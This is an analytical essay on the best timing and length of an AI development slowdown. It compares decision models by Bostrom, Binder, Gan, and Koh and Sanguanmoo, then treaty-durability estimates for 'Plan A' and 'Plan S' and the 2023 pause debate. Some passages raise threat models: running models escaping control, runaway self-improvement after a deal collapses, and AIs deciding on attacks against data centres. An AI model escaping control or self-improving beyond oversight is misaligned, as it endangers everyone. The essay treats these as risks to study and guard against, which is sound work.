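Very hard alignment can also justify a very long wait. The fourth row assumes the same slow research as the third but one tenth the background danger, which justifies waiting 85 years. A high starting risk also lengthens the wait. If the risk at launch is 90% and the background danger is 2%, the same slow research justifies waiting 29 years, because there is less to lose from other catastrophes in the meantime when the launch would probably fail. Two people who agree that alignment is extremely hard could therefore disagree about whether to wait at all, if one worries much more about nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

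McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to raise it otherwise. In the minimal model, delay lowers the total risk only if it also reduces the AI risk quickly enough.

The model leaves out a lot, including any limit on how long people can sustain a slowdown. It also counts only a successful launch as a good outcome, so a permanent halt can never be the best choice under it. Someone who would be content with a world that never built superintelligence would count the years of waiting as good in themselves and want to wait longer than the formula implies.

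### What people gain by learning while they wait

Suppose people think the three values of *k* in the table are equally likely, and the background danger is 2% a year. If they must choose the slowdown's length in advance, their best choice is about 4.7 years, which gives a 67.6% chance of a good outcome. If they knew *k* from the start, they would wait 3.2 years, 11 years or not at all, depending on its value, and their average chance would be 69.6%.

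In this example, an adaptive slowdown can gain at most two percentage points over the best fixed one, which gains almost 18 points over launching immediately. Learning is worth more when the background danger is lower, because people have longer to use what they learn. If the danger is 0.2%, the best fixed wait is about 40 years, and knowing *k* adds four points.

People also have to learn *k* in time. If they find out after three years, their chance is 69.5%, which is nearly the full benefit. If they wait seven years to find out, they do no better than with the fixed wait, and if they wait ten years, they do worse, at 65.7%. By then, if alignment turns out to have been easy, they have needlessly spent years exposed to other dangers.

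After three years, the risk at launch would be about 2% in the easy case, 37% in the middle case and 47% in the hard one. The easy case would be easy to recognize, but the other two would be hard to tell apart, especially as nobody can measure this risk directly. This matters because it would be better to wait another eight years in the middle case but to launch right away in the hard one. With these numbers, waiting is the safer choice for anyone unsure which of the two they face. Launching after three years in the middle case lowers the chance of a good outcome by about eight points, while waiting 11 years in the hard case lowers it by only two.

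An adaptive slowdown might not estimate *k* but simply require the risk at launch to fall below some standard. If the standard is 2%, people wait about 3 years in the easy case, 32 in the middle case and 161 in the hard one. With a background danger of 2% a year, people in the hard case have a 4% chance of surviving the wait and then launching safely, compared with 50% if they had launched at the start. With a background danger of 0.2% a year, the chance is 71%, not much below the best possible 77%. So a strict standard makes most sense to someone who thinks the world can wait safely for a very long time.

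### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for writing about the dangers of superintelligence, and much of his earlier work gave great weight to future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what launch date would be best for people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He says he would not endorse this view as the whole truth about ethics, and he leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether the world is a computer simulation.

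Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die every day, and that a superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Critics often compare building one to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like deciding whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could also die waiting.

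His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

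which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

He then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The structure is almost the same as in the minimal model, except that the cost of waiting is now ordinary death, at a rate of 2.5% a year. These are some of the best waits from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on the forum LessWrong:

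| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
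| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

As in the minimal model, very fast and very slow progress tend to favour an early launch, and a long wait is best only if the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Unlike in the minimal model, never launching can be best, because this model includes the years people live before a launch.

The risk can still be high after a short wait. If research lowers the risk that everyone dies by 10% a year, Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should launch once that risk falls to about 19%, because by then the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

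He also tries other assumptions about what people value. These matter most when alignment is hard and safety research reduces the risk slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. If people care 3% less about each successive year, they should wait 29 years, because distant centuries of life no longer count for much. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch now again. If, in addition, each extra year of life matters less to people the more years they already have, they should wait 4.4 years. But if the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is between 3.2 and 3.9 years in all four cases.

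### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may speed up once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. The fuller version of Bostrom's model therefore has two phases. The first lasts until people can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the second is any deliberate pause before they do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not sharply separate AGI from superintelligence.

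Bostrom expects very fast progress at the start of the pause, then slower progress as researchers use up the easier ideas. In most of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for another five years, and 2% after that.

In one of these examples, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. Two answers recur across his eight examples, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, which are the points at which he assumes progress slows. The short pause therefore depends on his assumption that most of the easy gains run out within about 16 months. Someone who thought AIs could keep up rapid alignment research for several years, as Plan A hopes, could put different rates into the same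 model and get a longer pause.

Bostrom also asks what people should do if they can choose when AGI arrives. Suppose it is ten years away, the risk is 50% today, and it falls by 5% a year until then. In the model, the best choice is to skip all ten years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years, because the risk falls too slowly in the early years to make up for the people who would die in the meantime. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down just before deploying it fully.

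In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is and must test it to find out. They first give equal weight to seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the example with AGI five years away, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another example, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk.

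Testing improves the result by between 0.1% and 3.6% on the model's measure of how well people do. The gain is modest, as in the minimal model, though Bostrom points out that he assumed infrequent and fairly weak tests. Better tests might also show researchers what to work on next, which the model leaves out. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Badly run pauses

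All these calculations assume that people can freely choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that a real attempt to pause could make things worse, for example by producing rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful surveillance system. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

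He thinks the danger of a pause depends on who does the pausing. A company that pauses while it is ahead needs no new government powers, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. That makes it relatively safe, but also short, because the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is also more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from a public movement against AI rather than from technical judgement. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would keep development from moving to other countries, but if it became permanent, AI development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China both stop large training runs for a set time and let inspectors verify that they have stopped.

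Bostrom lists these risks without estimating how likely any of them is, and he leaves them out of his calculations, so they can't show whether a real pause would do more harm than good. Some, such as the risk that an early pause discredits a later one, support his advice to pause late, but others, such as military exemptions, would be a problem at any time.

### What counts as the cost of waiting

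Bostrom cites an earlier model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, that has the same structure as the minimal model above. The only goal in Binder's model is for humanity to survive and reach a good future, so the only downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI drives humanity extinct. If that chance is 0.1% a year and research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes about 38 years. With the same starting risk and research progress, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after 9.4 years, with 19% of risk remaining. Alignment is equally hard in both models. The launch times differ mainly because Bostrom's model includes ordinary deaths among the harms of waiting, while Binder's includes only extinction.

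Binder's model also shows how a safety advance could backfire. A government that fears a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to about 9%, even though humanity would do better if it waited until the risk was 1%. If a newly published technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, that government might launch immediately.

Most criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns what he counts. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence, and that working out what each theory implies is useful. He agreed that caring about one's children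 favours a later launch, but said that caring about one's parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had put off.

That reply leaves a large gap, because the wish for the world not to end is the preference most likely to change the answer. One reader recalculated the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Every wait in the basic table grew by at least four years. So the advice to launch soon holds only for people who hardly care what happens after they die.

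Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for decisions that affect everyone. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. He also complained that the paper states conclusions such as the surgery comparison without repeating that they depend on this view. Bostrom answered that the title mentions existing people, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That may be true, but a government can care much more about the living than the unborn without being indifferent to extinction. In the reader's calculation, a little concern for the unborn was enough to add years to the wait.

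Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, and Bostrom thought that plausible. Clark (2026) soon headed a summary in *Import AI 445* with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares. He thinks anyone who wants to launch a superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. The comparison is weak here because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation doesn't risk everyone else's life.

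The reader who had recalculated the basic model also proposed an alternative that would kill 97% of people for certain and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. By the measure in Bostrom's simplest calculation, this is as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, but most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that he meant the calculation to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable.

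The same reader worried that following the model would delay the launch forever, since anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same advice to wait. This objection fails if safety research is working. In the basic model, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a certain level, and each year of research brings the risk closer to that level.

Others asked why the paper doesn't estimate the chance that medicine extends lives without superintelligence. In one example from Bostrom's tables, with a 50% risk, a steep fall in death rates lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this another reason to pause as late as possible.

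### Limits that change with the evidence

Unlike Bostrom's models, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes a company that knows at least as much about a technology as the regulator does, but gains more from going fast because it feels less of the harm or captures more of the gains. The company gradually scales up the technology, which may turn out to be good or bad, and nobody can undo a step. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is risky, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits.

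Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy does better for the regulator in the worst case than an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and forbids the company to go further. The company can always go slower without a penalty. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and since it is more willing to take risks than the public, the public would want it to slow down too. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they found a similar result for a cap on research that changes with the regulator's beliefs.

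Of the rules that offer this guarantee, only the speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it later. A government that promised a fixed ten-year halt might be tempted to end it after four years of good news, and companies would know that. The result also holds if the technology becomes safer during the wait, for example through alignment research.

This is a good argument for an adaptive slowdown over a fixed one, but it doesn't show how slow the limit should be. The regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad, and the model includes only one company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature.

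### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some ceiling and that the slowdown won't last too long. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The paper's numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements. On these estimates, AI developed at full speed goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival needs about a year to catch up, so the slowdown can add at most 12 months.

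Without any safety research, the danger from just running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that danger almost six times. At Gan's central estimate of productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety. The total is about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no policy can keep both promises.

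Gan also constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. For the first year, the company spends all its computing power on safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Even at 69%, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. But the company's customers get nothing from it for two and a half years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

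In this model, the danger of waiting comes from AI itself. A company that stops building stronger models still has to run the ones it has, and they might escape control. The value of a short pause, per month, is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for a month. Early on, *A* is large and *w* is tiny, so a pause is very valuable. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and there is little left to protect against, and from about month 16 of the 18 a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good.

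This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, but Gan's basic version assumes that early research is as productive as late research and stays as useful. If productivity instead triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time for a 12-month pause is a little over nine months in. Even then, the timing matters much less than whether there is a pause at all. Pausing at the best moment lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, and pausing at the start lowers it to 30%.

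If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. One AI Futures Project proposal would reserve most computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's model, if that research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. Making the company do its research with much older models raises the chance by 17 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by about five points, but only because computing power keeps growing, which lets the company move through the dangerous stages faster later.

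With a ceiling on danger, by contrast, the length of the slowdown depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. At Gan's central estimate, the ceiling delays AI by the 12 months that the rival allows. If safety research is half as productive as that estimate assumes, the delay is 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months.

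## How long could a slowdown hold, and should that make it shorter or longer?

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan expects, governments would have to maintain a slowdown for more than four years. Plan A needs ten years, and MIRI's halt could need several decades. Getting that much time depends on durability, or how long a slowdown lasts before it collapses or stops working.

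### What wears a slowdown down

Arms control treaties are probably the closest precedent. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Together they lasted about thirty years, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted only about two years after it took effect. A new American president pulled out in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was meeting its main commitments.

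*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that Plan A relies too heavily on inspection, because inspectors can find out whether a country is keeping its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them. Leaders, technology and the balance of power would all change during the deal. A deal that ran from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Plan A would also give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, which is a good reason for China to join and for a later American president to leave. The essay recommends starting with narrow, reversible commitments, third-party arbitration and domestic laws that can outlast a change of leader. Such a deal might last longer, but it would slow AI much less at first.

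Another weakness is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) compares this to scheduling a regular Cuban Missile Crisis. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose deal would improve on the current race. That is a reason to sign the deal, but it doesn't make the deal more likely to survive repeated crises.

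Countries could also cheat. Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. It also calculates that if a government hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, the government would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. A hidden project could copy published methods but couldn't easily get more chips.

Hidden chips are a bigger threat to a halt than to a slowdown. One of Plan A's authors pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while everyone else had much better AI, but might pull ahead if everyone else had stopped. But a halt would also leave the secret project with fewer published advances to copy.

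Even if nobody cheats, dangerous AI gets cheaper to train. Belrose noted in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years since 2006. If that trend and the threefold yearly fall in required computation that Scher and colleagues cite both continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000. If restrictions slowed the improvement in methods to a tenth of its old rate, the run would cost about $20 million. These are crude extrapolations. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better methods, but Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping such progress entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

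In July 2026, Lifland combined these dangers into an estimate, with wide error bars, that a deal like Plan A has a 35% to 40% chance of failing within five years. About half of that risk comes from the deal dissolving and half from it becoming badly weakened. The AI Futures Project's analysis puts the chance of failure within ten years at roughly 48%. Together, these figures imply that a deal that survives its first five years has only about a one-in-six chance of failing in the next five. That lower risk is plausible if institutions and habits form around the deal, but nobody has tested a deal of this kind except in war games, where one supporter of Plan A says it often broke down.

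### What happens if a pause ends suddenly

The usual worry about a sudden end is overhang. Most of the pause proposals of 2023 would have restricted training but not chip-making. On the trend Belrose cited, computing power per dollar would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause of this kind and 256-fold during a 20-year one. Governments could prevent a jump in capabilities by lifting the limits gradually, but a gradual end is unlikely if the pause ends because a treaty has collapsed.

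Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that Plan A would make this problem much worse, because it deliberately builds up chips while holding back methods. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. At that rate, self-improvement that would have taken a year without Plan A would take about two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

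Kokotajlo gave a lower figure when he discussed the objection with Lawfare in August. He guessed that ten times the computing power would make research about three times as fast. On that estimate, the year would shrink to about six weeks in 2033 and to four or five days in 2040. People would have a little more time to react, but not enough to do much alignment research.

The build-up could also make a collapse more likely. More companies and countries would gain the means for a sudden breakout, including banned methods that they could still read about. Anyone who suspected a rival of starting in secret would be tempted to start first.

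This objection should worry optimists about alignment more than pessimists. Davidson points out that if a race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, making it a hundred times as fast can't do much more harm. But the risk without a slowdown might have been only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have kept AI from improving itself very quickly. Plan A would remove that shortage, so its collapse could be far more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down.

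One reviewer of the plan doubts that speed is the main source of danger. The reviewer expects people to know more about alignment when the race restarts, and thinks this could outweigh the extra speed. That knowledge might be enough if a method that works on the AIs of 2033 also works on much more capable ones, but if the method needs adjusting for each new generation, two weeks would leave almost no time to adjust it.

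Plan A's safeguard is called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". America would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country could also disable the other's chips remotely. If the deal broke down, the new data centres would be destroyed or disabled, leaving both sides with roughly the chips they had at the start. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

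Davidson doubts that a government could detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when neither side fires, but if neither side attacks the other's data centres, the AI race goes ahead. To prevent quick rebuilding, a government would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, and the rival would retaliate in kind. By then, chip factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy.

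The alarm would also be more ambiguous than a radar warning of incoming missiles, because experts might disagree about whether the evidence showed a secret AI breakout. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision instead. That would mean trusting AIs to decide whether to attack another country's data centres, possibly before anyone had worked out how to trust them.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. According to an unofficial digest of the plan, *Executive summary* (2026), Larsen thinks building the data centres is a good idea only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both the inspections and the means of destruction are reliable.

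Davidson would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories while letting methods improve slowly. If the slowdown collapsed, AI progress would then be less explosive, but better methods could leak to hidden projects. Developers would also have to get more out of smaller models, whose reasoning might be harder to read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but thinks it would be easier to add chips later than to persuade governments to destroy existing ones.

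### A pause that never ends

Others worry that a slowdown would last too long. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) divides past moratoriums on technology into those soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Scientists soon ended the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research they had begun in 1974, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was also temporary. Human cloning, by contrast, remains illegal in many countries. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite ban on AI at between 10% and 50%, and thought campaigning for a pause without specifying its length would raise that chance. He thought such a ban would probably do more harm than good and would be much worse than a brief pause.

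Belrose fears the enforcement of a ban as well as the ban itself, because a world authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere might become a permanent tyranny. One critic replied that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but nuclear inspectors look for rare materials and large facilities, while AI inspectors might have to look for ordinary computers late in a long halt.

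It is consistent to worry both that a deal will collapse and that it will last forever, because a ban could be fragile at first and then become a habit. If Lifland's five-year risk of collapse never fell, only about 1% of deals would survive for 50 years. Nobody can know beforehand whether a particular ban will collapse or last.

The risk that a halt becomes permanent is a reason to decide in advance how it would end, but not necessarily a reason to make it short. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the halt would end only if both the United States and China consented, so a cautious or obstructive government could prolong it indefinitely. An automatic end date would prevent that, but it might arrive before anyone had solved alignment.

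### The dispute between Plan A and Plan S

Lifland thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on racing, but prefers Plan A, mainly because a deal may not last. If it dissolves after three years, researchers will have had much more help from AIs under Plan A, where the AIs keep improving, than under Plan S. Lifland would therefore keep raising capabilities as long as people are highly confident that this is safe.

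Continued progress might also strengthen the deal. Lifland hopes that better AIs will help develop technologies that stabilise it, though other uses of AI could destabilise it. In the Plan A scenario, lie detectors for humans become reliable in 2037, which makes it much harder for leaders to cheat. Voters would also have a reason to support the deal, because in the scenario the United States pays each citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033.

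However, many of these benefits arrive late. Under Plan A, AIs take about five years to reach the level of top human experts, and Lifland himself estimates a 35% to 40% chance that the deal fails before then. Less capable AIs would be useful in the meantime, but the vast workforce of expert AIs might never start work.

If the deal were very unlikely to fail, Lifland would consider the two plans close in value and might prefer Plan S. Even then, Lifland would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because of hidden projects and dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

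Supporters of Plan S reply that a flat ban is simpler and easier to keep. Under Plan A, officials would have to keep deciding which systems were safe while companies pressed them to approve the next one. One critic thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments are surprisingly competent, and points to cloning as a technology that the world has managed not to pursue. The comparison is limited because nobody was making large profits from human cloning. But the objection to relying on officials' judgement is strong, and Lifland accepts that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong.

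Another critic doubts that Plan A's benefits would justify its dangers. Dozens of companies would have to use the best safety methods correctly, year after year, on AIs that could cause a catastrophe. In this critic's view, such AIs would contribute little to the hardest alignment research. Bringing them close to the dangerous level could also weaken the deal by passing a natural place to stop. It would be much easier for governments to raise a ceiling they had already raised several times than to abandon a clear rule of "no new models."

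In remarks collected in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it could lead to Plan S by producing evidence that persuades world leaders to stop. He also expects people working with AIs to settle on wrong answers and ignore warnings, so he is counting on unusual competence and luck.

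Plan A and Plan S are more alike than their names suggest. Lifland's preferred version of Plan S is a halt of at least three to five years, followed by slower progress than in Plan A. Some supporters of a shutdown see it as Plan A with two or three further steps, and MIRI's leaders also want people to build superintelligence eventually. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to raise capabilities during the first few years of a deal.

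*AI 2040* recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks the deal is stable and early scaling, meaning raising capabilities further, would be unhelpful or too dangerous. It recommends Plan A to anyone who thinks the deal is unstable and early scaling would be helpful and safe. People who think the deal is unstable and scaling is dangerous fit neither recommendation and have to compare the two risks.

### An illustration with numbers

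Suppose a deal has a 37.5% chance of failing within five years, the middle of Lifland's range, and that the risk stays constant. This works out at about 9% a year. The deal then has a 39% chance of lasting ten years and about a 10% chance of lasting 25. (That is gloomier than the AI Futures Project's own ten-year figure, which gives it a 52% chance of lasting that long.)

Now suppose alignment needs 15 years of research under a halt, and researchers must finish it before the deal fails. Continued scaling would speed up the research but add some danger each year. The break-even figures below show how much danger scaling could add before a halt became the better choice. All the numbers are invented except the first five-year risk.

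| | Halt | Scaling makes research 3 times as fast | Scaling makes research 1.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years needed | 15 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Chance the deal lasts long enough, if the five-year risk is 37.5% | 24% | 62.5% | 31% |
| Break-even added danger per year | – | 17% | 2% |
| Chance the deal lasts long enough, if the five-year risk is 10% | 73% | 90% | 77% |
| Break-even added danger per year | – | 4% | 0.4% |

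If the deal is fragile and scaling triples the speed of research, scaling is the better choice unless it adds more than 17% a year to the chance of catastrophe. If scaling speeds research up by only a fifth, the limit drops to about 2% a year. The added danger includes any extra chance that scaling breaks the deal.

If *q* is the chance that the deal survives each year and *a* is how many times as fast scaling makes the research, then

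break-even added danger per year = 1 − *q*^(*a* − 1).

The formula doesn't include the number of years alignment needs. If the work took 30 years instead of 15, success would be less likely under either plan, but the break-even point would be the same. In this example, people who disagree about how much alignment work remains could still agree on whether to scale if they agreed about the deal's durability, the speedup and the added danger. In practice, someone who thinks alignment is very hard will often expect a smaller speedup and more danger, and will favour a halt for those reasons.

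The example favors scaling because it assumes the speedup starts immediately. If the speed of research stayed the same for the first five years and then tripled, the research would take a little over eight years. The deal would have a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the break-even would fall from 17% to about 7% a year.

The example also undervalues deals that fail early, since it treats unfinished work as worthless. Lifland's argument depends partly on that work having some value. After three years, the halt would have completed a fifth of the research, and the faster version of scaling would have completed three-fifths. How much this partial progress helps depends on whether most of the safety comes early or only from the last few steps.

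### Does a fragile deal call for a shorter slowdown?

A ten-year deal that collapses after seven years still lasts longer than a five-year deal would have, so the risk of collapse doesn't by itself justify planning a shorter slowdown. It does justify doing the most valuable work early. If the risk of collapse is a constant 9% a year, research scheduled for after the eighth year has less than an even chance of starting before the deal collapses.

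A shorter slowdown makes sense if a collapse would leave people worse off than a planned end. Suppose they could end the slowdown now, in good order, or continue for another year with a 9% chance of collapse. If the year goes well, the chance of a good outcome rises by *g* percentage points. If the deal collapses, the chance falls by *d* points. Ignoring other dangers, the extra year is worth it if

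0.91 × *g* > 0.09 × *d*.

Stopping is therefore better only if a collapse would lose about ten times as much as a successful year would gain. If another year of research would add three percentage points, a collapse would have to subtract more than 30.

Pessimists about alignment have less to lose if a slowdown collapses. If someone thinks a planned end to the slowdown today would have only a 10% chance of going well, a collapse can lower that chance by at most ten percentage points, so the extra year is worth it if research raises the chance by just over one point. An optimist who puts the chance at 90% could lose far more, and might sensibly end a fragile slowdown earlier. But a pessimist who thinks another year would achieve nothing has no reason to accept even a small risk of collapse.

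The balance can also change during the slowdown, because a collapse would do more harm as chips and banned methods accumulate, and each year of research may add less as the easier discoveries run out. Governments could reduce the harm from a collapse by limiting how many chips companies build, or by agreeing beforehand to raise the limits gradually if one side leaves. If they kept to those measures when the deal failed, they could reasonably plan for a longer slowdown, even if the deal were just as likely to fail.

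## Did beliefs predict positions in the 2023 pause debate, and have the two moved together since?

Much of today's argument about the pace of AI began in 2023, and many of the same people are still taking part. Their writing from that year can show whether those who thought alignment was harder also wanted AI to advance more slowly. Their later changes of mind offer a second test, because if beliefs about difficulty drive views on pace, the two should have changed together.

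### The six-month letter and the September debate

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't pause on their own. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

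Some people refused to sign the pause letter for reasons other than optimism. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one of the field's best-known pessimists, refused because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing, since only the signatories would stop and nobody would check on them.

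In September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing that in a successful pause, governments would ban models trained with more computing power than, say, GPT-4, and would leave smaller ones alone or put them under a regulator.

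Everyone in the debate was already worried, so it can show whether the more pessimistic participants wanted a longer stop, but not how worried people differ from people who dismiss the danger.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was probably the most pessimistic participant. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he agreed with another participant, David Manheim, that large training runs needed to pause, preferably through an international agreement. At the other end, Nora Belrose thought a pause would backfire.

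The main compromise that autumn was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add certain protections, or stop, if its models become dangerous in specified ways. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had helped develop the idea. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that good policies could greatly reduce the risk, though he didn't think voluntary promises could replace regulation. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe attacked the compromise in an essay. They wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop immediately.

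| Person | View of alignment or its dangers in 2023 | Preferred pace | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | Going well, as long as progress is gradual | No pause | A pause would harm alignment research and make takeoff more sudden |
| Matthew Barnett | Not central to his argument | No campaign for a pause of unspecified length | It might lead to a permanent ban |
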